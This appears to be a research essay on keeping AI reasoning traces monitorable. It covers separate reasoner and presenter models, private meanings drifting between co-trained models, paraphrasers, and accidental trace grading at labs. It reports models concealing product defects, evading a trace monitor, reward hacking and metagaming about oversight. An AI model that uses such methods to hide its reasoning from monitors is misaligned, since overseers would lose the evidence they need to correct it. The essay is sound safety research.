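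If the reasoner writes the tool calls, the plan and the patch come from the same model, and the presenter isn't used until the third turn, after the tests have scored the work. But tool calls often contain text for people to read, such as code comments or emails. If a grader scores that text for tone, and training uses the score to update the reasoner, the calls bring back shared-weight spillover. The developer could have the presenter rewrite such text before anyone grades it, or score the calls only by their results.

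Existing formats don't settle which model should make tool calls. OpenAI's harmony format, which gpt-oss uses, divides a model's output into channels. Calls to built-in tools normally go in the channel that holds the reasoning trace, while calls to developer-defined functions typically go in a separate commentary channel. Dividing the output between the two models by channel would give each model some of the calls, for reasons unrelated to oversight.

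Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* treats a series of tool calls as one assistant turn and requires developers to return the reasoning, complete and unmodified, with each tool result. This suits a design in which the reasoner writes the calls, because the reasoner can reread its earlier reasoning throughout the turn and the presenter adds no text to the context until the final reply.

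### Repeating the split at every step

In an online discussion of OpenAI's penalty experiment, one researcher proposed repeating the split at every step of a task. At each step, the model thinks in a private trace about how to win approval, then proposes a step for a grader to judge. Training reinforces each step only according to the grader's approval of that step, regardless of later results. This borrows from MONA, a method intended to stop models from setting up a reward hack over several steps. If an agent weakened the tests in the second turn to make the third look successful, ordinary training would reinforce the weakening. Under the proposal, the later success would not reinforce it, and the grader could object to the change when it appeared. A monitor would read the traces for hacks within a single step.

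In this plan, the monitor relies on traces that openly show the model's reasoning, and the grader's approval puts pressure on them. If approval trains the reasoner, traces that lead to less impressive proposals become less common, so conditioning spillover can occur at every step. A split reward is harder to apply here, because there is often no test that shows whether an intermediate step succeeded. The grader could judge only the action, such as the change to the code, and ignore the explanation. Even then, it would have to recognise a good step before seeing where it leads, and the model would have little chance to learn strategies that the grader doesn't understand.

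The presenter's text also accumulates in the context. By the tenth step, the reasoner could be reading nine of the presenter's earlier proposals. The developer could replace them with plain records of the actions and tool results, which the reasoner needs anyway.

*can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* raises two practical objections to using two models. It is hard to tell which one caused a wrong output, and the system has to switch models whenever reasoning starts or stops. Approval at each step would make errors easier to trace by narrowing down where they occurred, but it would also require more switching. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) reports negligible delay from switching with its method, Staged Decoding, which writes the trace with one adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a shared base model), then loads another for the answer. But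 this method switches only once per response, while a ten-step task split at every step would need about twenty switches.

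## How a reasoner can adapt to its presenter

The reasoner is trained on the reward that one particular presenter gets from each trace, so over thousands of updates it learns which traces that presenter uses well. If the presenter trains too, it learns how this particular reasoner tends to write. In game theory, the pair would be two players with a common payoff, which is the whole reward if both models train on it and the task reward if the reward is split. Both players gain by understanding each other better, and the payoff doesn't depend on whether anyone else can follow the reasoning.

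### How a phrase can change its meaning

Take an invented case in which the presenter writes the code and has to find out from the trace whether a job needs a full repair or a narrow patch. Each kind makes up half the jobs. The trace contains either "general fix" or "targeted fix". The reasoner writes "general fix" with probability $a$ when the job needs a full repair, and with probability $b$ when it needs a narrow patch. The presenter makes a full repair with probability $c$ after "general fix" and $d$ after "targeted fix". The pair's success rate is

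$$S=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-b)(c-d)$$

In ordinary English both differences are positive. If each is 0.8, the pair succeeds 82% of the time. The success rate is the same if each is −0.8, so that both models take "general fix" to mean a narrow patch. The reward is therefore the same in both cases, but a monitor can read the reasoning only when it is in ordinary English.

With a frozen presenter, $c-d$ is fixed, so training pushes the reasoner to use phrases with the meanings they already have for that presenter. When both models train, a pair that starts with clear English would have to pass through a stage where it succeeds only half the time before it could swap the meanings, and training discourages that drop in success. The risk of a swap is greater for phrases that carry almost no information about the task at the start. If $c-d$ starts at 0.02 or −0.02 by chance, training can amplify that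 small difference, whichever sign it has.

### Three ways the trace can change

The reasoner may write more clearly, because its presenter makes fewer mistakes with well-ordered traces. It may start drafting the user's reply, because its presenter does best when it has little left to write. Or its words may take on meanings that only the pair shares. In the invoice example, the changes would look like this:

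| Change | What the trace might contain | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer | The patch, then a plain list of the cases it covers | Usually helps |
| Drafted for the user | "I've updated the sorting function and the tests now pass" | Harms it, because the trace omits whatever the reply would omit |
| Shifted in meaning | "Handles the relevant cases", which to the pair now means the three invoices in the tests | Harms it most, because the monitor reads the sentence confidently and wrongly |

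Clearer traces can still leave out useful evidence, such as the false starts that would have shown a monitor why the reasoner gave up on a real repair. The reasoner is most likely to draft for the user under the full reward, where a discreet draft directly earns more reward. Under a split reward, it gains from drafting only if finished drafts help the presenter complete the task. A shift in meaning does less damage when it turns the trace into gibberish, since a developer would notice at once.

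### When speakers and listeners trained together

In 2019 and 2020, researchers measured shifts in meaning in networks far smaller than today's language models. These experiments are only an analogy for a reasoner and a presenter, but they include a record of what the words should have meant, which work on traces usually lacks.

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) linked a model that translated French into English with a second model that translated that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations. The researchers then trained the pair on picture captions, rewarding the first model only for the probability the second gave to the correct German. They scored both steps with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

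| Training on the captions | French to English | French to German through English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| English-to-German model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When both models trained freely, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. In one trained pair, the English message used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions that should have mentioned a child. The other model still translated "punk" as the German for "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

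Freezing the model that wrote the English prevented drift entirely and kept about three quarters of the gain. Rewarding fluency recovered much of the lost English, but some substitutions like "punk" disappeared only when Lee and colleagues also rewarded English that matched the picture. A developer who checks traces only for readability could miss the same kind of shift. Both rewards also improved the German, so using ordinary language did not make the pair less successful at this task.

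In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested trained speakers with human listeners. A speaker described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener had to pick the right one. A speaker that invented its language from scratch succeeded 98% of the time with the listener it had trained with, but human listeners did no better than chance with it. Another speaker, which learned the game and ordinary captioning together, succeeded 94% of the time with its own listener and 71% with people.

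In their most informative test for monitoring, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When only the choosing part of the speaker was trained, people did slightly better than the trained listener, at 92% against 88%. When the researchers also trained both models' image-processing networks, the listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. The listener still picked correctly, so the sentence must have carried information beyond its ordinary meaning. The researchers call this pragmatic drift.

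Other researchers tried to pull the models back towards human language periodically. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeatedly copied a model, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate samples from the copy. This reduced drift and improved the task score in a toy game and in translation. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) combined the method with further training on human text. By the time of the review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), researchers recognised pragmatic drift as well as drift in grammar and in literal meaning.

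### Training a solver to be clear to a weaker reader

Adapting to a partner can also make text easier for outsiders to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics. They first found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check in limited time.

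They then trained a solver, the prover, in rounds against a smaller model, the verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trained in two roles. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. Over the rounds, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Kim and Lee report that the legible model reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, a legibility tax of 20 points.

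So a solver that adapts to a weaker reader can become clearer to people too. But the verifier's only job was to catch errors, while a presenter's job is to write a good reply, and a trace can help with that even if an outsider couldn't check it. The game also rewards the solver's text directly, which separating the reasoner from the presenter is meant to avoid for traces, and it requires problems with known answers.

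Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as making it possible to verify whether a solution is right, regardless of how the model reasoned about it. A narrow patch could meet that definition even if the trace omits why the reasoner chose it, which is what a monitor most needs to know.

### When the model works out that someone will read

In all of these experiments, the models adapted through weight updates, which didn't require them to know that they had a partner. A capable reasoner might also adapt without training, by changing its trace when its prompt mentions a reader or when it guesses that there is one. A developer can test for this by keeping the weights fixed, varying the information about readers in the prompt, and comparing the traces.

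To adapt by inference, a model has to recognise that someone will read the trace and be able to write the trace differently. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measures the second ability, which it calls controllability. OpenAI gave 13 reasoning models problems with an added instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the trace that they were failing to comply, but continued to do so.

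Larger models had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning reduced control, and reinforcement learning cut one small open-weight model's controllability score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the score slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at present, and said it would report the score for future models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

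A single average may hide how well a model can leave things out of its reasoning trace. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, compared twelve models on instructions to add something to the trace, change its style or leave something out. Models that were good at adding and restyling tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out. Skill at leaving things out sometimes went with lower monitorability, while the other skills mostly went with higher monitorability. A reasoner that hides a shortcut has to leave something out, so a low score for writing in capitals is weak evidence that it can't hide one. Some models also have far more control than OpenAI's range suggests. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, averaged 50% on a different set of tasks.

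Low controllability is weak evidence about whether a model will adapt through training. The model that used "punk" for "child" could not have followed an instruction to do so, but it learned the habit because it earned reward.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives the most detailed account of whether models recognise that they have readers. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given, such as whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. The researchers followed part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of traces in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on capability tests, and it increased even where traces did not get longer.

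Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" also became more common, and they increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be judging the model. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this. The model had no separate presenter, so ordinary reinforcement learning can apparently shift the meaning of words in a trace by itself. A developer who finds odd usage in a split system therefore can't assume that the split caused it.

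Later training changed the rate of metagaming unevenly across tests. On an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. On a test of deliberate underperformance, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. On a test involving falsified logs, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model in that last test had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In real use, the researchers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns, though the two rates come from different models.

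A reasoner that writes "the final reply will be checked, so keep this out of it" gives the monitor useful evidence. The greater danger is that it acts on this thought without writing it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues reproduced an example designed by Haskins and colleagues. Documents taught GPT-OSS-120B to conceal product defects from customers, then described a trace monitor and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found reasoning about concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward was based on the trace. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials.

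### A frozen, weaker or changing presenter

A frozen presenter can't learn new meanings, which rules out conventions that need both models to change. The reasoner can still find and exploit that presenter's quirks. Lazaridou and colleagues tried freezing the listener while retraining four of their speakers. People then understood three of the speakers better, by 1 to 6 points, and the fourth worse, by 3 points. The fourth speaker scored 80% with the frozen listener and 68% with people, so it had learned something that worked only on the listener.

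It is uncertain how far a language model could go in this direction. In an exchange on Demski's page about a trained planner that writes for a frozen one, one side argued that ordinary readable text would be the best way to convey more than 99% of the information. The other side replied that this depends on how many strange inputs can steer a language model and how easily training finds them, which researchers could test.

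Part of the hope in making the presenter weaker was that it couldn't scheme without help from the trace. One participant in the same discussion expected the Face to be "quite dumb", perhaps no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A weak presenter also needs things spelled out, which favours clear traces. But it may need the whole reply spelled out, which favours a reasoner that drafts the reply for the user in its trace. A weaker reader doesn't guarantee clearer writing, either. When Kim and Lee tried a verifier a third the size of their main one, they saw little improvement in the solutions' readability.

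Changing presenters at random makes private conventions less profitable. With $K$ presenters chosen equally often, a trace's score becomes

$$\bar Q(z)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q_{\phi_k}(z)$$

Suppose a phrase raises success by 10 points with one presenter out of five, and lowers it by 5 points with each of the other four because they misread it. Its average effect is $(10-4\times5)/5=-2$ points, so training discourages the phrase.

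This works only while the presenters differ. If all five keep training on the same reasoner's traces, they can all learn the phrase, and if they started as copies of one model, they may share the same quirks from the beginning. The developer could avoid this by regularly resetting them. In their game, Kim and Lee similarly restarted both the verifier and the translator from their original weights in every round. They also trained each verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds, giving each round twice the weight of the one before. But each reset erases what the presenters have learned, including real skill at the job.

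### A paraphraser between the models

Demski worried that language models respond to patterns people can't see, as image classifiers respond to tiny changes in pixels, and that training will strengthen any pattern that helps, readable or not. Rewarding the reasoner for readable traces wouldn't solve this, because a grader can find a trace readable and still miss the pattern. Kokotajlo's fullest proposal includes a paraphraser that rewords the trace to destroy any signal that depends on exact wording.

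He set two conditions for a paraphraser to work. It must cover the alternative ways to express the same content very well, so that its choice among them randomises any hidden pattern. The trace must also not be able to steer it, because a reasoner might otherwise learn inputs that make the paraphraser pass the pattern on.

The formula from the start of this section shows why coverage matters. Suppose the two phrases are true synonyms and the paraphraser picks one at random in a share $r$ of cases, leaving the wording alone in the rest. The success rate becomes

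$$S=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-r)(a-b)(c-d)$$

At $r=1$, the choice of synonym can't affect the reward, so training doesn't favor giving it a meaning. At $r=0.9$, a tenth of the incentive remains, and a long trace contains many such choices.

Even a perfect paraphraser would leave a good deal unchanged. It can't restore an admission that the reasoner left out, and if a trace reads like a draft for the user, the paraphrase will too. If a convention depends on which true fact the speaker mentions, it survives paraphrasing, because changing "Mike has a hat" to "Mike is wearing a hat" still mentions the hat. The paraphraser also has to copy code and figures exactly or risk breaking the answer, and exact copies can preserve a pattern.

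The paraphraser should also be frozen. If it is trained on the pair's reward, training pushes it to preserve whatever helps the presenter. Demski also suggested penalising the reasoner when small changes of wording alter the result, or rewarding traces that stay useful after paraphrasing. Both would make the signal more robust, but they apply reward to the trace itself.

### Training for monitorability

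Another approach is to train for informative traces and penalise new codes. Anwar and colleagues had earlier rewarded traces for how much they reveal about the answer. That reward alone doesn't favour plain English, because a private code between trace and answer is informative too. They expected today's monitors to fail mostly for other reasons, such as being misled by a plausible excuse, but noted that if a model did develop a code, monitors would fail mainly because they couldn't read it.

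In the October 2026 work, Anwar and colleagues therefore added a constraint on how the model answers after a given trace. They measure the change from the original model with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which for the original probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the new ones $\pi$ is

$$\chi^2=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x,z)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,z)}-1$$

Suppose the original model wrote a narrow patch 10% of the time after the phrase "handles the relevant cases" and a real repair the other 90%. If the narrow patch rises to 15%, the divergence is about 0.03. If the phrase becomes a code for the narrow patch, and the patch then follows it 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9^2/0.1+0.1^2/0.9-1\approx7.1$. The experiments allowed between 0.4 and 1. Limiting only how often each answer occurs overall wouldn't prevent such a code, because a model could keep the same mix of answers while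 swapping what its traces mean.

The protection is weaker for rare codes. If the shift affects one trace in 20 and the rest don't change, the average divergence is about 0.36, which is below the smallest of those limits.

The researchers tested the method on models with damaged traces. For the model that concealed product defects, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained. For the small coding model they had trained to evade a monitor, hacks fell from 86.3% of solutions to 26.6%, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest solutions. Without the constraint, the monitor caught a larger share of hacks (54.5%), but false alarms rose to 20.1% and far fewer solutions really worked. The constraint therefore kept the model useful, but there is no evidence that it prevented a private code, since nobody established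 that one would have formed without it.

The method also helped monitors better predict unsafe replies from undamaged models on three safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, for example, one monitor's balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe replies equally, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. But the constraint still lets the model choose which traces it writes, and Anwar and colleagues say that no training objective can guarantee a model won't learn to manipulate them.

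They used a single model throughout. If one model reasoned and another wrote the answer, the reward for informative traces would apply to the reasoner and the constraint would apply to the presenter. Freezing the presenter would be the strictest version of the constraint because it allows no divergence from the original. Allowing a little divergence would let the presenter improve its replies while keeping its reading of the trace close to the original.

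### A swap test for private meanings

A developer can look for joint adaptation by replacing the trained presenter with a fresh one, a copy from before the joint training. Some loss of reward is expected, because the fresh presenter has had less practice. The developer can estimate that part by making the same swap with an untrained reasoner, which has had no chance to adapt to anyone. These success rates are invented:

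| | Trained presenter | Fresh presenter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reasoner | 86% | 70% | 16 points |
| Untrained reasoner | 62% | 56% | 6 points |

The trained presenter adds 6 points even with ordinary traces. The other 10 points depend on the two models having trained together. With 1,000 independent attempts in each cell, the standard error on those 10 points is about 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 200 attempts, it would be over 6 points and the test would be largely inconclusive. The developer should score only performance on the task, since a fresh presenter will write less polished replies.

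The speaker and listener experiments show roughly what a strong result looks like. When Lazaridou and colleagues replaced each speaker's own listener with the fixed one, the speaker that had learned captioning and the game together fell from 94% to 71%, while one that had learned only captioning fell from 78% to 77%.

A gap of 10 points could appear even if no meanings have shifted, because the trained reasoner may write longer or more technical traces that any presenter would need practice to use. To check this, the developer could also test a presenter that has trained for just as long with a different reasoner. If it reaches about 85% with the trained reasoner's traces, lack of practice explains most of the gap. If it stays near 70%, private meanings become more likely, and the next step is to find the phrases after which the two presenters' answers differ most and have people read them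 in context.

A small gap is also weak evidence of safety. A fresh presenter built from the same base model may share the quirks that the reasoner has learned to exploit, so at least one replacement should come from a different family of models. A reasoner that drafts the reply to the user would also show a small gap, because any presenter can copy the draft. To catch this, the developer has to check whether traces and replies grow more alike during training.

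## How graders, raters and later training runs put pressure on the trace

A developer can give the reasoner its own weights, keep presentation reward out of its updates and control what the presenter reads, and still train the trace by accident if whatever scores the answer also reads the trace. The calculations so far assumed that this never happens, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that some of their scoring systems had read the trace. Yan and Hewitt list such leaks among the threats to monitorability, along with deliberate penalties from a monitor and having one model write both the trace and the answer.

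### How a leak changes the reasoner's update

A training system typically keeps a record of each attempt, with the prompt, the trace, any tool calls and the answer. Each environment (a type of task together with the code that scores it) passes part of that record to a grader. If the code passes on the whole record, the grader reads the trace. This doesn't cause a crash, and the scores may look normal.

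The reward then depends on both texts. Under a split reward, the reasoner's update becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}}(y,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]$$

A frank trace can lose points even when it leads to the same reply as a vague one. Freezing the presenter or narrowing what it reads doesn't help, because this pressure doesn't pass through the presenter.

A leak into the presentation grader alone does less harm. The split reward keeps that grader's score out of the reasoner's update. The presenter trains on the score, but a deduction that depends only on the trace is the same for every reply that could follow it, so on average it favours none of them. If both models train on the full reward, a leak into either grader puts pressure on the reasoner.

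Suppose the task grader in the earlier example of a frank and a discreet trace deducts half a point whenever it reads the frank one, but the trace leaks to it in only 8% of attempts. The frank trace then scores 0.04 less on average. Training takes about 330 steps of size 1 to reduce the frank trace from half of attempts to 10%, compared with 26 when the gap was 0.5. If the trace leaks in 1.5% of attempts, it takes about 1,770 steps. So a small leak slows the loss of frankness but doesn't prevent it. The loss could be much faster within one kind of task if all the leaks occur there and the reasoner learns separate habits for it.

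### Anthropic's repeated exposures

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card, or public report, for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on traces. In April 2026, in a report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of that model's reinforcement-learning episodes. In some cases this code included preference models, which score responses by how likely people are to prefer them. The error was confined to tasks that involved operating graphical interfaces, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

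Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. In one test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not make the model worse at mathematics, so it probably wasn't relying on a hidden code for that work. But a paraphrase test can't detect whether the model has stopped admitting things in its reasoning.

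In one earlier case, according to Redwood Research, Anthropic exposed Opus 4's traces to its oversight signal, apparently because avoiding this was not a clear priority. In another, a technical error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Commenters on Redwood Research's post added that the problem had continued in Opus 4.7, affecting 7.8% of episodes, and to a much lesser extent in Opus 4.8. One of them, citing the system card, said the reduction had no significant effect on how often the model completed a secret side task unnoticed, or on one set of monitorability tests. That is mildly reassuring, though the two models presumably differ in other ways too.

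One commenter argued that the 8% error could not have mattered, because a grader of office work scores only whether the work was done. Others replied that a grader's instructions often include general rules of conduct, and that even a grader asked only about completion might mark down a stated plan to cheat. The first argument holds for code that only runs tests, since the wording of a trace doesn't affect the result. The reply is more convincing for preference models, and Anthropic says that some of those did see traces.

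Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think these accidents are the main cause. He suspects the models don't distinguish strongly between the spaces for thinking and answering, so training on answers changes both. If he is right, separate weights would address a larger problem at Anthropic than the leaks.

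### What OpenAI found when it checked

Redwood's post on Anthropic praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its traces out of training. OpenAI later reported that graders had read the traces of some of its recent models too, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. It had built a system to detect such training automatically and had run it on past training runs. OpenAI showed a draft of its report to outside researchers, and Redwood Research published their assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that read the traces scored 1.5% of attempts, though the reviewer could not tell whether that meant 1.5% of the whole run or of one part.

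OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, for two reasons. It found no easily measured effect on the scores when it compared graders that could see the trace with graders that couldn't, and its monitorability score, g-mean², stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the monitorability score was unaffected, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

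The grader comparison needs a baseline, because a language model's scores change somewhat whenever its instructions do. Graders given the trace agreed with graders not given it about as often as two graders without the trace agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. That rules out a large effect. But as the reviewer points out, if rewording the prompt changes 3% of scores, a further 1% caused by the trace could easily go unnoticed.

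The effect of showing a grader the trace also depends on which scores change. Random changes to 1% of scores only add noise to training, but if those changes are all deductions for admitting a shortcut, they steadily discourage admissions. A developer could test for this by collecting a few hundred traces that contain admissions and grading each reply with and without its trace. An effect that changes one score in a thousand across all attempts might change most of the scores in that sample.

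The monitorability results are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, across 13 evaluations, the model was somewhat less monitorable overall than GPT-5 Thinking and slightly more monitorable than GPT-5.2 Thinking. Its score fell substantially on tests of whether material in its memory influenced its answers and on tests of misaligned behaviour. The drop on the misaligned behaviour tests came entirely from a set of tests for scheming. After reading samples, OpenAI attributed much of that drop to a mismatch between what the monitor flagged and what the answer grader counted as misconduct. It plans to leave out both the scheming and the memory tests until it has improved them.

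That explanation may well be correct, but the scheming tests are probably among those most relevant to the worry that a model has learned to keep quiet about its goals, and they are the tests OpenAI trusts least.

The score can also fall for reasons unrelated to training. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the score on tests of deliberate underperformance appeared to drop late in a training run. The drop turned out to be noise: the model had mostly stopped underperforming, but the metric still included problems where it seemed to do so by chance. Their corrected method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect, then computes the score from the rest. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* had earlier found that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to reduce monitorability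 meaningfully. A sharp fall during the affected stages would therefore have stood out, though a slight or narrow one might not have.

### What a rare disclosure could reveal, and how it could vanish

The reviewer describes a scenario that would fit all of OpenAI's published evidence. A model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks down those attempts and no others. Over the run, the model learns to stop mentioning the goal while still having it. Its traces don't change in any other important way, so the monitorability score stays the same. The review gives the share of all attempts involved as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the product is ten times smaller:

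$$1.5\%\times0.1\%=0.015\times0.001=1.5\times10^{-5}$$

That is 15 attempts in a million. The larger figure fits a different scenario in the review, where seeing the trace changes 1% of the affected grader's scores.

The reviewer supposes the whole run might have covered ten trillion tokens. If so, about 150 million of them would come from attempts in which the grader penalised the disclosure. An evaluation would still rarely catch such a statement. Guan and colleagues draw 30 samples per condition for each problem, and a statement that appears in one of every thousand samples would show up in a set that size only about 3% of the time.

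Under the two-trace model, a disclosure this rare would fade slowly, because it is seldom written and therefore seldom penalized. If the grader deducts a full point, the average penalty for the disclosure is 0.015 points, because only 1.5% of attempts go to that grader. The size of the gradient on the disclosure's logit is about 0.001 × 0.015, again 15 in a million. Halving the disclosure rate would take about 67,000 steps of size 1. This calculation treats the disclosure as an isolated choice, but in a real network, penalties for more common admissions could carry over to it and remove it much sooner.

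Whether the run was long enough to damage monitorability depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used, which is commercially sensitive. The reviewer thinks it plausible that even 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of that amount would exceed the training in almost any published study of how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. OpenAI responded with experiments in which it deliberately trained on traces. All but one had more samples under pressure than any of the affected released models, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change. The reviewer found this compelling for those properties, such as how confident the trace sounds, but wanted OpenAI to also test a model's rare mentions of misaligned goals, which might change at a very different rate.

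Overall, the reviewer said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the affected models, and put the chance that the training had taught them to leave misaligned goals or similar things out of their traces at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, a monitor would probably still catch a model that set out to do damage, since the model would be likely to reveal this in its trace. The more serious effect would be losing evidence that the model was misaligned in the first place. These judgements depend largely on trusting OpenAI's account, and the reviewer wrote that a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively would need more information to find the evidence convincing.

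### Finding leaks before they train anything

Redwood's post on Anthropic suggested having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. This would almost certainly have exposed the 8% error, provided that the reader knew to look for traces. Smaller leaks need far more reading:

| Share of attempts exposed | Chance that 100 random records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
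|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (just above the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

These figures assume that the records come from the whole run. Before training, a developer may not have a representative sample, and the available records could contain no examples of a leak confined to the last stages. Reading extra records from those stages would help, because late training can influence behaviour disproportionately.

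Redwood also proposed an automatic test. The developer changes only the trace in a stored attempt and reruns the reward code. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the trace is affecting the reward. The test can run on thousands of attempts, but it could miss a grader that reads every trace and reacts only to rare statements. Planting a unique string in the trace and searching every grader's input for it would catch that case.

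Redwood Research estimated that noticing Anthropic's error when it first arose would have taken a few person-hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would take a couple of person-weeks. One commenter added that software teams routinely prevent this sort of mistake with tests that run before every release.

Separate models make access controls simpler. The reasoner can write its traces to storage that the monitor can read and the graders can't, so scoring code that tries to read a trace by mistake fails with an error instead of passing it to a grader. A single model produces the trace and answer as one stream of text, which the developer has to split correctly in every environment. The controls still depend on a clear policy. In a later post, Redwood Research staff said they were unsure whether Google DeepMind trains on traces intentionally, because its safety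 report for Gemini 4 seemed to mention the practice only in passing.

### Raters who see the reasoning

A trace can affect the reward even when no grader receives the trace. Many developers train a reward model on people's ratings, then use it to score millions of attempts. If the raters saw the traces, their ratings partly reflect their opinions of the reasoning.

Suppose that raters deduct one point for a frank trace, whatever the reply says, and that the reward model learns to predict their ratings from the replies alone. In the earlier example, the presenter discloses the penalised fact after 60% of frank traces and 10% of discreet ones. If the two traces are equally common, the share of replies that follow a frank trace is

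$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.1}\approx86\%\ \text{with the disclosure},\qquad \frac{0.4}{0.4+0.9}\approx31\%\ \text{without it}$$

The reward model therefore learns to score replies with the disclosure about 0.55 points lower, although no rater objected to the disclosure itself. If the reasoner is then trained on that score, frank traces lose 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 0.27 points on average. More than a quarter of the raters' deduction has then reached the trace, though someone checking the graders' inputs would find nothing wrong.

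If raters see the reasoning trace, their ratings can put pressure on it even when the reasoner and the writer have separate weights. Splitting the reward prevents this if the developer counts the ratings only as presentation reward, but raters often give one mark for overall helpfulness, which mixes presentation with success at the task. The simplest protection is to show raters only what users will see. Other people can still read traces to look for misconduct, as long as their findings stay out of the reward model's training data. Products that display a summary of the reasoning create a similar risk if the company trains on users' ratings, since some users will be reacting to the summary.

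### Fixing a run after reading its traces

A developer who reads traces, changes the environments and trains again is supervising the traces indirectly, so the traces are no longer the unsupervised text that Korbak and colleagues compare to activations. The developer keeps the changes that stop the monitor's warnings, so the monitor still affects training even though it supplies no gradient.

Suppose there are 100 possible fixes for an environment where the model cheats. Twenty would stop the cheating, 10 would only stop the model from mentioning it, and 70 would change nothing. If the developer accepts any fix after which the monitor finds no more cheating, a third of the acceptable fixes only hide it. If the developer also runs hidden tests on the model's work, and these expose 8 of the 10 fixes that hide cheating, only 2 of the remaining 22 would hide it.

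Separate weights offer little protection here, because the developer is choosing between whole systems. But this kind of selection is much weaker than reinforcement learning. Choosing one of eight runs provides at most 3 bits, while a training run may use millions of scores. The danger grows if the developer repeats the cycle many times and always checks the result with the same monitor.

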